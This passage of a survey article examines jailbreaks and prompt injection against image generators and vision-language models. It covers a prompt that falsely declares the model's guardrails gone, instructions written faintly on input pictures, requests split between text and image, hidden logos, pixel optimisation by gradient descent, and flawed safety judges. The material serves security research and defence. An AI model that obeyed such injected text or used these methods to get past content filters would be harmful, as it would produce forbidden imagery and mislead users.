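An operator may also lose a useful checkpoint with a unified model. DALL-E 3's rewriter produced text that a filter could examine. Wang and Huang (2026) point out in *Unsafe by Reciprocity* that a unified model can pass rewritten prompts and chains of reasoning between understanding and drawing internally. They exploited this in two open models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Their attack instructs the model to expand a request into a more literal and detailed visual description, then draws from the result. It relies on the same ability to elaborate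 a short prompt that DALL-E 3 uses to soften requests, but the attacker gives the instructions instead of the operator and uses them for the opposite purpose.

A unified model's safety training for text doesn't fully carry over to pictures. Lee and colleagues sent harmful requests to 15 models and had three other models judge the responses. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 26.4% of requests for a picture and 6.2% of requests for text. The figures for Gemini 2.5 were 44.0% and 36.4%. Of the 12 models that did both tasks, 11 did worse with pictures. The two sets of requests covered different subjects, which may explain some of the difference.

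Legible writing makes attacks more dangerous because a picture can now contain an answer, as the attack in *TYPO* showed. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine infographics from ChatGPT Images 2.0, and in a few cases the expert judged them accurate enough to help a novice with dangerous work. In response, OpenAI applied a special biology policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs.

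The image model itself can also confuse data with instructions when a request includes lettering. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) examines requests in which some words are meant only to appear as writing in the picture. If someone orders a birthday card with the name of a sailing club on it, an unrequested boat may appear in the background. The study's attack puts the unwanted subject only in the words to be drawn, and a separate check confirms that the rest of the request doesn't mention it. The evaluation then covers the lettering and looks for the subject in the rest of the picture.

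In that study the attacker writes the whole request, so none of it comes from a more trusted source. A greeting-card website, by contrast, might insert a customer's words into a fixed prompt. Those words are supposed to be data, as in a web form, but they end up directing the picture. This is closer to SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection, than most published attacks on image generators are.

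Some commercial services still divide the work among several models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks requests before they go to a separate image model, and a reasoning model that monitors both the input and the finished picture. OpenAI has since released version 2.6.

### Violent pictures that nobody described

In May 2026, the British security company Mindgard tested variations of a prompt that was circulating online because ChatGPT responded to it with eerie pictures. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, changing a word or two was enough to produce images of graphic violence, some of it sexual. The prompt told the model that its guardrails were gone and that it could generate without restriction, but didn't name a subject.

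If someone had typed this into a bare copy of Stable Diffusion, the words about guardrails would have become part of the image description. ChatGPT's language model can interpret them as a statement about its own rules, and it chooses a subject when the user leaves one out. A filter that checks the user's message for violent content won't find any, because the model adds the violence after receiving the message. The false announcement is an attempt to override the operator's rules, so the attack is a jailbreak that at least resembles an injection. Mindgard's account doesn't show whether the model disregarded written instructions or its safety training failed, and Alt and colleagues would use different names for the two cases.

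Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, called the prompt "perfectly innocent-looking" (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*). This seems to conflict with Mindgard's own description of the prompt, because ordinary users rarely tell an image service that its restrictions no longer apply. A filter could learn to recognise at least the common forms of this claim.

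Mindgard informed OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. IBTimes UK reports that the BBC later reviewed pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model and asked the company about them. OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that small variations still worked, and suspected that OpenAI had only put a simple classifier in front of the service.

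According to Mindgard, the same prompt worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, though the pictures looked more like horror film stills than photographs of real crimes. When journalists tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The company sells security testing and has published no success rates, so its examples show that such pictures were possible but not how easily an ordinary user could get one.

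Mindgard blames the training data, and a model must have learned from something similar to draw such scenes. The wording of the prompt may matter too. If a prompt says that the model's restrictions are gone and gives no other subject, the model may treat the restrictions as the subject and draw what they normally forbid. Comparing the results with those of an equally open-ended prompt that doesn't mention restrictions would help separate the two explanations.

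Earlier in the year, Mindgard had reported a related weakness in which text made to look like system instructions could influence how ChatGPT handled image requests.

### Image agents that read the web

In all of these cases, the attacker is the user. Indirect injection requires a service that reads material from other people, which image services have begun to do. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live search results in its thinking mode, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* compares it in this respect to Google's Nano Banana Pro.

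*ToolArtist* (2026) describes such an agent in more detail. A language model receives the user's request, searches the web and gets back the title and text of the pages it finds. It can also search for pictures and pass them to the generator as references. It condenses what it has found into a visual description, calls the drawing tool and reviews the result. A planted line, such as the hidden request for a lemonade advertisement on the village fair's web page, would reach the language model with the page text and could end up in the description. The review might catch the unexpected bottle, but the same model does the reviewing and is unlikely to reject the image if it has already treated the planted line as part of the task.

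The research literature appears to contain no documented attack of this kind on an image agent that reads the web. Someone may have reported one elsewhere, and the absence may only reflect how new these agents are. Image services that search the web were not yet common in January 2025, when Alt and colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic scenario for harm from the generated picture.

Prompt injection against language-model agents is well documented. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) with helping to introduce the idea of indirect injection. According to the survey, later benchmarks measured success rates above 60% across leading models, and attacks on coding assistants succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases.

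The consequences are also more serious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that planted text can distort an agent's answer and also affect how it navigates pages and chooses tools. The agent may then take actions its user never wanted or expose private information. If an assistant can read a user's mail and send messages, one successful injection could make it forward the mail to a stranger.

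An image agent whose only tools are search and drawing can do much less damage. An attack may give the user an advertisement, a picture of the wrong thing or an infographic with a false number, and it may reveal the operator's instructions. Web search adds some risk because a query could in principle carry details from the conversation to another party. The danger grows with the tools and data that the language model can reach. Many people now make pictures inside a general assistant. If that assistant can also open their files and send their mail, an instruction planted on a web page could do as much harm during a request for a poster as during any other task.

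OpenAI's safety reports for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention prompt injection. The published tests use prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, so they don't cover cases where the user's request is harmless and the attack comes from a web page.

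## Instructions hidden or written inside input images

Many image services also accept pictures, which users upload to edit them, copy their style or point out an object. A picture may contain text, such as a shop sign or a note someone has added, that can act as a second prompt. With x for the input picture, the generator computes G(p, x, z), but an ordinary prompt filter F still checks only p. A user can therefore leave p empty and write the request on x, where F does not check it.

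Text in an input image can affect the output in two ways. In some generators, it shifts the input image's embedding, which steers the generated image. In others, a multimodal model reads the text and follows it as an instruction.

### Words that shift the embedding

Some generators pass the input picture through CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and a photograph of a sign reading "bakery" often comes with text containing the same word. A printed word can therefore move a picture's embedding towards the thing it names, almost as if that thing were in the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

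Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Text*, printed the word "hat" on portraits and asked four generators only to make them look like old film photographs. They used a CLIP score, a scaled cosine similarity, to measure how closely the results matched the word. The average score rose from 17.4 without the word to 22.6 with it, though this doesn't show how many of the pictures contained a hat. Nouns had a much larger effect than verbs or adjectives. The researchers also hid words in near-black letters on black borders, where viewers would hardly notice them. The score for "hat" then rose by one point on average, mostly because of one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

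Stable Diffusion 3 was less sensitive in the same study. It received the image as a compressed latent rather than a CLIP embedding, which supports the explanation that the effect comes from the embedding.

In a follow-up, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, replaced the single words with whole instructions, such as one to give the character a hat. They call these typographic visual prompts. The generators had two tasks, the film-photograph style and a full-body figure on a stage, with 500 portraits for each. As a defence, the researchers added an order to ignore the text in the image to the typed prompt. These are the CLIP scores for "hat":

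| Generator | No writing | Written instruction | Written instruction, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP (the design of DALL-E 2) | 16.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16.3 | 21.9 | 22.1 |
| SDXL | 17.3 | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 17.4 | 23.1 | 23.5 |

The full instruction averaged 22.8, close to the result for the word alone in the earlier study. That makes sense if the embedding captures "hat" but little of the sentence around it. The defence probably failed because the order to ignore the writing became part of the description, like any other words in the prompt.

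By contrast, the full instruction influenced pictures from two commercial services, OpenAI's GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina, more than the bare word did, which suggests that a model was reading the sentence. Cheng and colleagues published sample pictures for these services but no scores. They also found that Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted the attack.

Existing filters offered little protection in the 2024 study. Five kinds of prompt filter passed the request because the typed words described only a film photograph. An image checker flagged 16.6% of outputs when the printed word was meant to produce nudity and 4.0% when it was meant to produce blood. These percentages cover all outputs, including any that the word did not change.

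### Requests written on the picture

Recent editing models let users request changes by marking a picture with circles, arrows and short notes. For example, a user can circle a vase and write "make it blue" beside it. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such marks to make forbidden requests and left the typed prompt empty. This is a jailbreak rather than an attack on an unsuspecting user, because the person who marks the picture also uploads it.

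Their benchmark, IESBench, has 1,054 marked pictures in 15 risk categories, which range from violence to forged documents and false medical images. The study's abstract gives success rates of 80.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 (70.3% in the detailed results). However, these figures count every request that the service did not refuse, so they are bypass rates. A stricter measure counts only edits that carried out the request and scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

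| Model | Not refused | Valid and high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (online version) | 97.5% | 73.8% |

On a sample of the edits, the judge's result on the stricter measure was close to that of human raters (75.0% against 75.1%), although it gave higher harmfulness scores on average. Its instructions also included considering a higher score when an edit could harm a group or the public, so whether an edit meets the threshold of 4 can depend on that wider harm as well as on the picture itself.

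Hou and colleagues typed out the same requests for a fifth of the benchmark to see how much the marks contributed. The share of valid, high-risk edits rose from 44.9% with typed requests to 71.2% with marked pictures on Nano Banana Pro, and from 42.0% to 54.1% on GPT Image 1.5. The other two models seldom refused either version, and the marks slightly lowered their share because the models sometimes misread them.

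Hou and colleagues attribute the weakness to safety training and filters that deal mainly with text. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in chatbots.

Editing also makes harm harder for an image checker to detect. A photograph of a price tag looks harmless whether or not someone has altered the price, so the checker would have to compare the finished picture with the original. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 94.0% of requests to tamper with commercial documents and 39.8% of those in the child-abuse category.

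### Splitting the request between text and picture

Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, tested newer models in October 2026 and added a third way to make a request. The typed text names only the thing to change, such as "the cup on the table". A separate picture shows an icon for "replace" and a teapot. Neither contains the complete request, but the model can put the two together. Ye and colleagues presented 766 forbidden edits in all three ways, with the model Gemma 4 as the judge. The table gives the share of valid, high-risk edits:

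| Model | Typed request | Request written on the picture | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

GPT Image 2 was the best of the four models at blocking typed requests, but it lost most of that advantage when the request was placed in the image. Splitting the request had little additional effect on two of the models.

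Ye and colleagues also use "attack success rate" to mean the share of requests that the service did not refuse, and one of their control tests shows that this can be misleading. When they removed the picture that held the harmful half of the request, the rate on GPT Image 2 rose from 68.3% to 95.8% because the remaining text gave the service almost no reason to refuse. But only 8.5% of the attempts produced a valid, high-risk edit.

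### Asking the model to check the request

Hou and colleagues' defence requires no training. Some open editing models encode the request with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and can answer in text. Before the new picture is generated, the defence prompts this model to judge whether the edited picture would be safe and legal. This turns the visual request into language, where the model's safety training is stronger. The defence reuses what the model has already computed about the picture, so it adds only about 2% to Qwen-Image-Edit's running time.

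On the local version of Qwen-Image-Edit, the defence reduced the share of accepted attacks from 100% to 66.9%, and the share of valid, high-risk edits from 90.3% to 61.7%. Hou and colleagues say the defence works less well against fabricated or misleading information because countering it requires knowledge of the world. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, since the defended model accepted 53.4% of requests for visual misinformation, compared with 87.0% of requests for violent scenes.

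Ye and colleagues measured how often such a check blocks harmless requests. On their cases, it rejected 76.1% of the attacks written on pictures and 68.4% of the split attacks, but it accepted only 44 of 100 harmless split requests. Their own version, which first identifies the target, action and details of the edit, rejected 93.1% of the split attacks but accepted only 11 of the harmless requests. With a looser safety rule, it accepted 60 of the harmless requests but rejected only 66.8% of attacks.

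A simpler approach is to extract the writing from the image and pass it to an ordinary text filter. This rejected 78.2% of requests written in words but only 4.1% of the split requests, where icons and pictures replaced the words.

### Pictures that someone else has marked

Suppose a user downloads a photograph of a picnic and asks an editing service to add a bottle of lemonade. Someone else has hidden a lemonade company's logo in the photograph's sky, and the new bottle carries that logo, so the user is the victim of the attack. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on current editing models.

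In the researchers' main scenario, an attacker runs a cheap image service that hides a faint logo in every picture. The logo's colour values differ from the background by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a model of human vision rated as invisible. A user then edits one of these pictures with a trustworthy service, without mentioning a brand. The researchers tested six logos and invented patterns, and used another model, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether the hidden design was visible after editing. It was visible in 52.3% of edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of edits by GPT Image 1.5. When the researchers hid nothing, the design appeared by chance in 2.7% of edits.

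Those rates were measured under favourable conditions. The attacker's service called for plain backgrounds, where a faint pattern survives better, and Sun and colleagues chose edits that suited each logo. In a preliminary test, a hidden car maker's logo appeared in 45% of edits that added a car but only 4% of those that added a bag.

The attack has the same structure as indirect prompt injection, because a third party plants material in the input and the model treats it as part of what the user wants. It stretches the usual idea of prompt injection, though, because the planted material is a logo rather than an instruction. An unrequested advertisement is a mild example of the harm that Alt and colleagues had considered mostly theoretical, and Sun and colleagues point out that the same method could insert worse content.

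The usual checks would find nothing forbidden in the request or the finished picture. Sun and colleagues instead separate the background from the main subject and have another model redraw it before the edit. They report that this worked in 87.4% of cases in the main scenario and 92.3% in a second scenario, where the user had downloaded a generator that an attacker had trained to hide logos.

There is less evidence on written instructions from a third party. The two studies by Cheng and colleagues come closest, because they paired a harmless typed prompt with writing that asked for something else, but most of the generators they tested are now old. Hou and colleagues left the typed prompt empty, and Ye and colleagues typed text that was part of the attack. Their results show that current editors follow notes on a picture, but not what happens when a third party's note conflicts with the user's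 request.

### The same channel in models that answer in text

Words in an image can also misdirect a model that answers in text. The attacker wants the model to give a particular answer, or to take an action if it controls other tools. *DE-FIVE* (2026) gives the example of a résumé with a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant for an interview. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) lists leaking private data as another possible goal.

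Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, asked the open model Llava-Next-72B to identify the breeds of cats and dogs in 500 photographs, with four answers to choose from. The model was right 91.0% of the time. Zhu then added to the photographs a faint written instruction to name a particular wrong breed. The model named that breed for up to 37.6% of the photographs when the writing changed colour values by at most 8 out of 255, and for 76.6% when the limit was 32.

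Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tried to make GPT-4-turbo reply with a fixed string of letters by using instructions written in an image. With bright purple writing, twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When the writing was hard to see because its color matched the background, the best configuration succeeded 64% of the time. Very small letters almost never worked. The model received only the picture, so the instructions had to override its tendency to describe pictures but did not have to compete with a user's request.

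Cheng and colleagues included a question with the image in the text-answering half of their 2025 study. For one harmless target word, GPT-4o gave the exact answer specified by the writing in the image in 60.0% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 66.5%. Instructing the models to ignore text in the image reduced those rates to 12.0% and 50.0%. The same instruction didn't help with image generators that rely on CLIP, which can't follow instructions.

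The ability to follow instructions also makes a model more vulnerable. Zhu found that small models could transcribe the text in an image but didn't follow its instructions, while the largest models did both. There are exceptions, such as InternVL, whose medium-sized version was more vulnerable than its largest in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

Success is easier to assess in these experiments than in image editing, because software can check whether an answer exactly matches the target. With an edited picture, a judge has to decide whether it shows the right thing and how harmful it is.

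### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

The attacks described so far rely on writing, symbols or logos that a person could recognise if the markings were prominent enough. An attacker with a model's weights can also search for a pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person but steers the model. This is easier than searching for an adversarial prompt.

A search over words has to choose from a fixed list of tokens. The gradient may indicate that the best vector for some position lies between those of "scarlet" and "balloon", but there may be no token with that vector. The search then has to use an existing token, whose vector may be so far away that the gradient's prediction is wrong.

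A pixel's colour values, by contrast, can change in tiny steps, and a search can adjust all of them at once. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats

```
x_new = clip( x + α · sign( ∇ log p(ŷ | x, q) ) )
```

Here x is the picture, q the user's question, ŷ the answer the attacker wants and α the step size. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make ŷ more likely. Clipping keeps each value within a set distance of its original so that the picture looks unchanged.

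Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. A 672 by 672 pixel picture has about 1.35 million colour values. Suppose shifting any one of them by a single level in the right direction raises the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by a millionth. If the effects add up, shifting all of them raises it by 1.35, which makes the answer almost four times as likely. In a 20-word prompt, there are only 20 words to change, and a reader may notice each change.

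An attacker can apply the same method to a generator that uses CLIP's image encoder, adjusting the pixels until the picture's embedding is close to that of a forbidden concept. The attacker then doesn't need to find words that pass a prompt filter.

This advantage shrinks when the attacker doesn't have the target's weights. Zhu prepared pixel patterns on a smaller surrogate model, or on the image encoder that both models share, and tried them on Llava-Next-72B. The patterns produced the attacker's answer at most 12.6% of the time, compared with 76.6% for faint writing under the same limit on colour changes. Their success rate was lowest (5.4%) when they had to pass through the model's image-resizing software. Writing worked better because large models share the ability to read, while a pixel pattern depends on details of the network it was made for.

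## Success rates and transfer between systems

Zhu's pixel patterns mostly failed when transferred to another model. It is harder to tell whether adversarial prompts for image generators transfer better, because two studies can report very different success rates for the same attack.

### One attack, several success rates

Suppose every picture from an attacker's prompts has a 10% chance of breaking the rules. If the attacker makes k pictures per prompt and needs only one, the chance of success is

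```
P = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^k
```

With three pictures, this is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%. More tries make the same attack look better still:

| Pictures per prompt | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one violation | 10% | 27% | 34% | 57% | 96% |

Published tests have used all of these numbers of pictures. For example, Lyu and colleagues made four per prompt with PLA, and Zheng and colleagues made eight with JANUS.

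The formula assumes that all prompts work equally well. If one prompt in ten always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 10% however many pictures the attacker made. Readers therefore can't convert exactly between the success rate per prompt and the rate per picture. If 13.3% of prompts succeed at least once in three tries, the share of pictures that break the rules could be anywhere from 4.4% (one per successful prompt) to 13.3% (all three).

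Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, counts an attempt only if it gets past both checks and yields a harmful picture that matches what the original prompt asked for. A bypass rate measures only whether attempts get past the filters. If 80% of prompts pass and a quarter of those lead to a violation, one paper can report 80% and another 20%.

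A bypass rate also means little unless we know how many harmful prompts the filter misses without an attack. Jin and colleagues ran 5,750 harmful prompts through several filters, about a third of them from the attack MMA-Diffusion and the rest collected from users and earlier studies. A word list missed 84% of them, so an attack that gets 84% of its prompts past a similar list may have added nothing. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 56%. GPT-4o missed only 9%, but it flagged 55% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

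Even the starting prompts can be mislabeled. Many studies take theirs from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts meant to produce inappropriate pictures. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel them, 36.3% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. Another 35.1% raised only copyright problems, a category the original labels didn't include, and the share with sexual content fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. Across all the collections they checked, 36.8% of the supposedly harmful prompts were safe or irrelevant.

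Such errors distort both kinds of rate. If 36 of 100 prompts are harmless, and a filter passes all of those and half of the other 64, the bypass rate is 68%, although the filter missed only 50% of the harmful prompts. The harmless prompts lower the violation rate, however, because they rarely produce a forbidden picture.

### Judges that miss violations or see too many

Most studies use an automatic judge to decide which pictures break the rules. In September 2026 the security company White Circle published a detailed check of the usual judges in *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers labelled about 1,300 pictures from several services as showing no or only a weak violation, a borderline case or an explicit violation, and counted only the explicit violations. They then compared the judges' labels with their own.

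The table gives their results for nudity. Each cell lists precision (the share of flagged pictures that people also called explicit), followed by recall (the share of explicit pictures that the judge flagged).

| Judge | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% |
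| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 80% / 19% | 22% / 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% |

NudeNet, an open detector that many studies use, found about four of the 53 explicit pictures from DALL-E 3. InternVL2, an open vision-language model, flagged about 60 of 64 pictures from GPT-Image-2, although people had found only 21 violations. Gemini did better because Kharlapenko and colleagues had written strict criteria for it and revised them after looking at its mistakes in trial runs. Even so, about a third of the pictures it flagged on the two OpenAI models were false alarms.

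These pictures were harder to judge than average because they came from attacks and the sample included extra pictures with high Gemini scores. Pictures that people rated borderline also count as false alarms here. On Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, NudeNet had 88% precision and 55% recall, presumably because more of the violations there were blatant.

Part of the difficulty may come from what surrounds the forbidden content. Xie, Xie and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, found that image classifiers can miss a violation when only the harmless parts of a picture change. A classifier might recognise a nude figure in an empty scene but miss the same figure in a group of clothed people. Services use the same kind of classifier to check images. If a study's judge resembles the service's checker, it will tend to miss the same pictures the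 checker let through.

False alarms do the most damage when real violations are rare. The rate that a study measures is

```
measured = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)
```

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures. On an unprotected generator where half the pictures are violations, the measured violation rate is 47.5%, which is close to the truth. On a strict service where only 1% are violations, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most of the flagged pictures are harmless. A judge that seemed adequate for old open models can therefore be badly misleading on a commercial service.

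An automated attack makes this worse if it uses the judge's score as its reward. It then optimizes for pictures that the judge will flag, and harmless pictures that the judge flags by mistake are often easier to produce than real violations.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagree. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, and only 0.24 for hateful pictures. Some language models couldn't serve as judges. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score more than 200 of 582 pictures.

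### What remained of earlier results

Kharlapenko and colleagues then re-tested earlier attacks with Gemini as the judge. In the clearest cases, they scored the same images from a single run with both judges, so only the judge changed. The success rate of curiosity-driven red-teaming, a method from work on language models, fell from 100% under its own judge to 0% under Gemini. The success rate of a reconstruction of FGPI, an attack that trains a prompt writer on a judge's feedback, fell from 73.3% of prompts to 6.7%.

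RPG-RT's success rate on DALL-E 3 fell from 52% to 0.3%, but these figures overstate the drop because the first is a share of 33 prompts and the second a share of 990 pictures. Three of the pictures were violations, and they came from at most three prompts, or 9% of the 33. Measured by prompt, the success rate therefore fell from 52% to 9% or less.

Cao and colleagues counted 31.3% of RPG-RT's pictures on DALL-E 3 as successes. Their ten test prompts aren't public, so Kharlapenko and colleagues chose 33 others from those Cao's team had released. The fall to 0.3% may reflect the different prompts or changes OpenAI made to the service between the tests, as well as the stricter judge.

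On older open models, SneakyPrompt, the perception-guided jailbreak and MACPrompt, which mixes fragments of several languages, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, almost as often as originally reported. On DALL-E 3, all three scored 0% even under their own judges, so bad judging can't explain the drop. The service either blocked the prompts or drew something harmless. Kharlapenko and colleagues believe that companies often patch their services against prompts that people have written and published, which would make such results go out of date quickly.

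The most informative experiment kept the generator the same and changed only the filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran FLUX.2-klein, a small open generator, behind OpenAI's moderation tool and set the threshold for sexual content at either 0.85, which is permissive, or 0.05, which is strict:

| Attack, trained with Gemini as the judge | Filter at 0.85 | Filter at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 13.0% | 0% |
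| FGPI reconstruction | 8.3% | 0% |

These are shares of pictures. The attackers had learned under the permissive filter, and nothing they had learned worked under the strict one.

Training under the strict filter didn't help, because there were almost no successful examples to learn from. While collecting examples for FGPI, the researchers got 51 violations from 1,444 pictures at the permissive setting and 3 from 1,550 at the strict one. RPG-RT can start without any successes, but its prompts stayed close to the human-written ones it started from. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it simpler starting prompts, it produced no violations.

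### White Circle's own attack

RISE, White Circle's own attack, uses a language model to write general strategies for composing prompts, keeps and varies the strategies whose pictures come closest to a violation, and then applies the best ones to new scenes. The model was a public version of Qwen3-32B without its refusals. For each service, the search used 2,500 queries, and the five best strategies then got another 1,500. A prompt succeeded if at least one of three pictures was a violation:

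| Service | During the search, confirmed by people | Best strategies, according to Gemini | Best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The last column, which holds the main results, counts only violations that human reviewers confirmed. The reviewers rejected up to almost half of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes. The figures may be somewhat too low, since Gemini also misses violations. Each figure is based on at most 500 prompts, so 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 means about 16 successful prompts.

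News reports tended to omit these details. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) reported a success rate of 13% of attempts, but the figure is a share of prompts, with three pictures each, and applies only to DALL-E 3.

In OpenAI's own tests, 0.9% of pictures from Images 2.0 in instant mode were forbidden ones that got through. The 3.3% of prompts in RISE corresponds to 1.1% to 3.3% of pictures, so the two results are closer than they look, though they come from different prompts and cover different kinds of content.

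The study has clear limits. The annotators belonged to the team that developed the attack, and they had little guidance on how to classify borderline cases. Several of the re-tests are reconstructions, because the original code, training data or starting prompts weren't available. The comparison between methods also covers only one kind of content, female nudity, which all the services forbid and which people can label fairly consistently.

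Success rates were often much higher for other content than for nudity, so a low rate for nudity is a poor guide to how a service handles other content. Gemini flagged 54.9% of prompts for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, but in a labelled sample, only 38% of the violent pictures it flagged were real violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the two numbers to get an adjusted rate of 20.9%. The rate for hateful pictures, adjusted in the same way, was 31.0% on GPT-Image-2 and 32.9% on DALL-E 3.

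White Circle later tested newer models, and some did worse than the ones they replaced. According to EURweb, which cites Startup Fortune, RISE succeeded in 20.7% of cases on Google's Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% on its predecessor, and in 7.8% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3%. The older figures include only violations that people confirmed. EURweb says the new images were scored under criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could mean that the new figures are based on Gemini's verdicts alone. If so, they should be compared with the older models' Gemini-only rates of 15.8% and 5.1%, and the increases would be smaller.

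Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two possible explanations from White Circle. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. Neither has been proven. OpenAI says the safeguards of Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions. If the filters changed little while the generator got better at drawing what an indirect description implies, the gap between filter and generator would have widened, which fits the first explanation.

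Kharlapenko has complained that there are no agreed minimum standards for testing the safety of image generators, according to Infobae. Without such standards, a comparison between two models is most reliable when the same team tests both with the same method and judge.

### Between generators with related text encoders

Transfer is simplest between two generators that share a text encoder. A prompt has the same embedding in both, so a search that used only the embedding doesn't need to be repeated for the second generator. The networks that generate the image may still process that embedding differently, and the filters may differ too.

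The available tests fit this idea but don't isolate the encoder's effect. MMP-Attack's suffixes mostly kept working between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Those generators use separately trained versions of CLIP, so the suffixes didn't depend on identical weights.

*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tests transfer between less similar generators. Its attack describes forbidden content through metaphor and context. The experimenters prepared prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and an image checker, then used them unchanged on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with the same filters. More than half still succeeded by both of the paper's measures. All three generators use CLIP, but the newer two also use the T5 encoder. The paper attributes the modest drop in success to differences in how well the generators infer what a metaphor implies.

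That explanation depends little on a shared encoder, because a readable metaphor should work on any generator that can interpret it. Testing the encoder's role would require swapping the encoder in one generator, keeping the filters the same, and seeing which prompts stop working.

Together, the metaphor test and White Circle's experiment with the two thresholds suggest that the filter is a bigger obstacle than the generator. Prompts still worked on a different generator when the filters stayed the same, but trained attackers failed completely when the filter became stricter and the generator stayed the same. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different attacks and judges. It would explain, though, why good results on a collection of open generators are often a poor guide to results on a commercial service.

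### From open models to commercial services

An attacker who prepares prompts on an open model saves money and avoids a series of failed requests that could get an account banned. *GenBreak* (2025, accepted at CVPR 2026) trains a language model to write prompts for an accessible surrogate generator, rewarding it both for avoiding filters and for producing harmful pictures. To test transfer, the experimenters then tried the prompts once each on three commercial services.

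*GenBreak* reports both a plain bypass rate and a stricter rate that counts only prompts that also produced a harmful picture. Its design avoids two common problems, repeated tries and bypasses that produce nothing harmful. However, two of the three services tested ran FLUX.1, a family of generators with versions that anyone can download. Success there shows that prompts can get past a company's filters, but it is weaker evidence about proprietary generators such as GPT-Image-2.

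Attacks succeeded less often in White Circle's tests of such generators. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 prompts that another attack, DREAM, had produced against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filters. About 0.8% succeeded on DALL-E 3, as judged by Gemini, and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2.

In another test, they took groups of prompts already tried on their local copy of FLUX.2 and trained a private language model to favour the higher-scoring prompts in each group. Its success rate on FLUX.2 rose from 3.9% to 6.8%. The improvement didn't carry over to DALL-E 3, where the trained model had a success rate of 5.4% and the untrained one 6.2%.

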